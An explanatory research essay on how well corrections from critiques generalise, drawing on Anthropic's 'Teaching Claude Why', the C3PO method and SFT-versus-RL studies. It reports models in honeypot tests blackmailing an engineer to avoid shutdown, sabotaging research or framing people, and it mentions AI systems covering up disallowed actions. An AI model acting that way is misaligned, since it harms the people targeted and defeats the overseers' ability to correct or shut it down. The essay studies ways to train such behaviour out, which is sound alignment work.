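A correction is most valuable when a model also applies it to prompts that no critic has seen. Most experiments with critiques test this only lightly, for instance by training on puzzles and testing on more puzzles generated by the same program. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested on situations much less like the training data in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail and other misconduct when it faced a dilemma itself.

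### From giving advice to resisting temptation

In the fictional test scenarios, Claude works as an agent with a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it. Kutasov and colleagues call such scenarios honeypots. In one, Claude reads emails revealing that the man in charge of shutting it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. It could not have learned about the scenarios in pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published them.

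The researchers first trained on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of them and responded to each, and a judge model discarded the responses in which Claude gave in to the temptation to misbehave. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%. Nobody had revised these transcripts, so they were not corrected demonstrations.

A second version added instructions to the system prompt, the text from a developer that precedes a conversation. The most effective instructions told Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed the instructions before training on the responses, and the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, says the responses were rewritten, but the longer account says Claude wrote new ones with the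 instructions in place.

The third dataset, "difficult advice", does consist of corrected demonstrations, and in it the user has the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, explains what the decision depends on and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

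Claude drafted each question, improved it, and answered it with part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) in the system prompt. A new instance of Claude then received the question, the answer and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to follow that section as closely as possible. As in Constitutional AI, the model revised its own answers, but here it always had a relevant principle to work from and did not have to criticise an answer from earlier in its own conversation.

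| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misalignment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22 |
| Honeypots, filtered responses | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, responses under added instructions | 29 | about 3 |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 | about 1 |
| Difficult advice, complete procedure | 3 | about 1 |
| Difficult advice, questions not improved | | 2 |
| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | | 19 |

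The difficult advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth of the text. The introduction to the longer account gives the misalignment rate for difficult advice as zero. Nearly all of the effect depended on the final rewrite. Without it, the rate was 19%, only three points below the untrained model's, although the questions were about the same dilemmas and Claude had the constitution in its context when it first answered them. The subject of the conversations therefore can't explain the improvement.

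Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not improve the results, even though it had greatly reduced misbehaviour in similar scenarios. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. The researchers plot these scores but do not give the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

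Results from Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, while Anthropic reports that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. That score means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on honeypots like those in the test. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such honeypot training. Anthropic also changed many other things between these models, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

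### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues think that the best training data showed Claude why some actions are better than others. The honeypot experiments partly support this. Every response in those datasets avoided the bait, but the ones written under added instructions discussed the ethics at greater length. One such response lists Claude's obligations, criticises the unfair test that created the temptation, and proposes raising the problem through proper channels. A response written without the instructions also refuses to sabotage a competitor, but gives the reason in only a sentence or two. The difference remained when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. They had switched off Claude's hidden reasoning, so these reasons were in the visible text that the model learned to imitate.

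Another explanation is that the filtered responses left the model with little to learn. Filtering removes the responses that take the bait and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If Claude took the bait 22% of the time in the training scenarios too, the distance between the targets and its own behaviour was

KL(filtered responses ‖ model) = −log 0.78 = 0.25

for a whole transcript averaging about 3,000 tokens. A model that learned the lesson perfectly would never take the bait, but almost everything in the dataset was text it would have written anyway. Responses written under added instructions were probably further from its usual behaviour, so they would have changed it more whether or not their reasons were good.

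One variant of the experiment suggests that training on well-behaved responses reduces misalignment more when those responses are less expected after the prompt. The researchers placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training. They report that this lowered the misalignment rate further, because the instruction by itself made misbehaviour more likely. The responses did not need to give better reasons for this to work.

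It is similarly unclear which changes mattered in the rewriting step for difficult advice. The reviser might have added reasons, removed bad advice, changed the tone or done all three, and Kutasov and colleagues did not measure the effect of each. A cleaner test would give the same advice with and without its reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* came close to this. Its results suggest that reasons help a model learn where a rule applies, but it did not test an agent with an incentive to misbehave.

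Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, neither of which were about the test scenarios. Together, these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that had not yet had full safety training. The pipeline for these documents included a critique-and-revision step, in which a new instance of Claude listed the ways a draft departed from the constitution and then rewrote it. The revised texts were general reading material, not demonstrations of how to answer a prompt.

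The stories often described a character's decisions and inner state, which fits the idea that reasons matter. But the researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. They also describe this training as changing the model's expectations about how AIs behave. A model could learn these expectations without understanding the arguments for good behaviour.

### Improvements that stay narrow

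Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This fits the earlier results, which show signs of the same problem. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, a gap that Kutasov and colleagues still found in Opus 4.5. A zero on the blackmail test has not ruled out other misconduct. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed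 cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

Some evidence suggests that targeted training can also carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop remedies for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and checked for improvement on several safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

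This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that training on honeypots did not improve the audits, because each agent worked on one well-defined failure and used several benchmarks for it. Corrected behaviour probably carries over more easily from some tests of deception to another than from resisting blackmail to behaving well in general.

### A critique applied too widely

A model can also apply a correction where it doesn't belong. Someone who tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss may still want them in messages to friends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with 100 pieces of feedback that apply only in certain situations. Half came from the researchers and half from GPT-4.

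Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO) turns one sentence of feedback into three sets of prompts. Suppose the feedback is that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a queue in Python. It also writes near-scope prompts, which resemble the in-scope ones but should not trigger the change, such as a question about good C++ libraries. Out-of-scope prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing dataset.

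Mistral-7B, the model in training, answers all the prompts. For the in-scope prompts it also revises its answers to follow the feedback, and each revision forms a preference pair with the original. The loss is

loss = DPO loss on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × SFT loss on out-of-scope answers + λ₂ × SFT loss on near-scope answers

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. SFT has an unusual role here. Its targets are the model's original answers to prompts that the feedback does not cover, so it discourages change instead of teaching the correction.

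Stephan and colleagues also trained models on the same revisions with SFT alone, with SFT plus the examples of unchanged behaviour, and with DPO alone. In the table, the in-scope score is the average improvement in following the feedback, with a maximum of 1. The change elsewhere is the average absolute change in following the feedback on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and zero is the best score. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the change elsewhere.

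| Method | In-scope score | Change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| SFT on revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| SFT on revisions and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt produced the best score in cases where the feedback applied, but it also changed many other answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback was relevant lowered that score and reduced the changes to other answers.

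With only the revisions as training data, SFT was better than DPO at both following the feedback and preserving other behaviour. When the data also included cases that the critique did not cover, where behaviour should stay the same, DPO was much better than SFT at following the feedback and almost as good at preserving other behaviour.

Adding examples of unchanged behaviour lowered the in-scope score from 0.470 to 0.367 with SFT but raised it from 0.326 to 0.563 with DPO. If the only problem with DPO without these examples had been applying the feedback too widely, its in-scope score should have been high. It may have damaged the model's answers more generally, perhaps by moving probability to text outside the preference pairs. The measure of change elsewhere would also reflect such damage, because it counts answers that follow the feedback less than before as well as those that follow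 it more.

DPO and SFT could in theory produce the same result from these revisions. Let p_start be the original model's distribution over answers to a prompt and p_rev the distribution of its revised answers. Stephan and colleagues show that the best policy for DPO on such pairs is

best policy(y) ∝ p_start(y) × [ p_rev(y) / p_start(y) ]^(1/β)

If β is 1, p_start cancels and the best policy is p_rev, which is also the target of SFT on the revisions. A smaller β exaggerates the difference between revisions and originals. Suppose 60% of the original emails contain emojis and 10% of the revised ones do. The best policy then uses emojis in 10% of emails with β at 1 and in 0.8% with β at 0.5. The derivation treats originals and revisions as independent samples, although the reviser works from a particular original.

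This formula applies separately to each prompt in the training data. It places no restriction on prompts outside the data, where overgeneralisation occurs, so the extra SFT terms have to prevent it. When Stephan and colleagues instead tried to prevent all change outside the feedback's scope, by replacing those terms with a stricter penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, the model followed the feedback much less well.

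The experiment is a better test of whether a model applies a critique only to the cases it covers than of transfer to new tasks. The researchers split the prompts in each category between training and testing, so the test prompts were new but similar to those in training. The feedback also indicated where it applied, which a critique of a single answer often doesn't. For example, "The date is wrong" doesn't specify whether the model should check dates more carefully in future or only learn one fact.

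### Imitation and reinforcement learning under changed rules

Some of the best-known evidence on transfer compares imitation with reinforcement learning and involves no critiques. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tests models on two tasks: GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, in which a model navigates using images. After training, the researchers change a task's rules, such as what the face cards are worth in the card game, or its visual appearance.

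Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to both kinds of change, while those trained with SFT tended to memorise the training rules. Rewards for correct final answers also improved the models' recognition of what was in the images. However, reinforcement learning started from a model already trained with SFT, which the model needed to produce answers in a consistent format. The experiment therefore supports adding reinforcement learning after SFT but doesn't show that it could replace SFT.

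The comparison also varies several things at once, so better transfer could come from the objective, from who wrote the training text, or from continued practice as the model improves.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training data to explain why reinforcement learning usually generalises better than SFT in models that process images and text. It proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. It also cites evidence that, in relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's answers can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning. If filtering narrows the gap, then the gap is not due entirely to SFT's imitation objective.

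The Claude experiments support this view. SFT on difficult advice gave a misalignment rate of 19% with the original answers and about 1% with the rewritten ones. The same model wrote both sets and the training objective was the same, so the difference must come from the content of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues also report using the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, and seeing similar effects. They give no figures, but the result suggests that the choice of situations and the standard for a good answer can matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

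The training objective matters even when the text is the same. Stephan and colleagues used identical revisions for SFT and DPO and got very different results. In Song and colleagues' experiments on learning from second attempts, training on both failed and successful attempts worked better than SFT on the successful ones alone, although the model had written all of them.

*RL's Razor*, another comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT, is about how much a model forgets when it learns something new, which is a separate question from how widely it applies what it has learned. A model could keep all its old abilities and still apply a correction only in the situations it was trained on. A model that applied the correction everywhere could also lose useful behaviour.

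### The missing comparison

Answering this directly for critiques would require training a model on the same revisions with SFT and with a preference objective, then testing whether the correction carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Xu and colleagues and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made this training comparison, but they measured general performance, which doesn't show whether a model has learned to avoid the criticised mistakes. Stephan and colleagues measured whether models made the requested change, but only on prompts similar to those in training.

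The procedure for difficult advice already produces the data such an experiment needs. Each question has a first answer, a rewritten answer and the section of the constitution that guided the rewrite. One copy of the model could be trained with SFT on the rewritten answers, and another with DPO to prefer them to the first answers. A third could be trained with DPO and added examples of ordinary conversations in which its answers should stay the same, as in C3PO. The honeypots and the wider audits would then show how far the correction carried over beyond giving advice in each copy.
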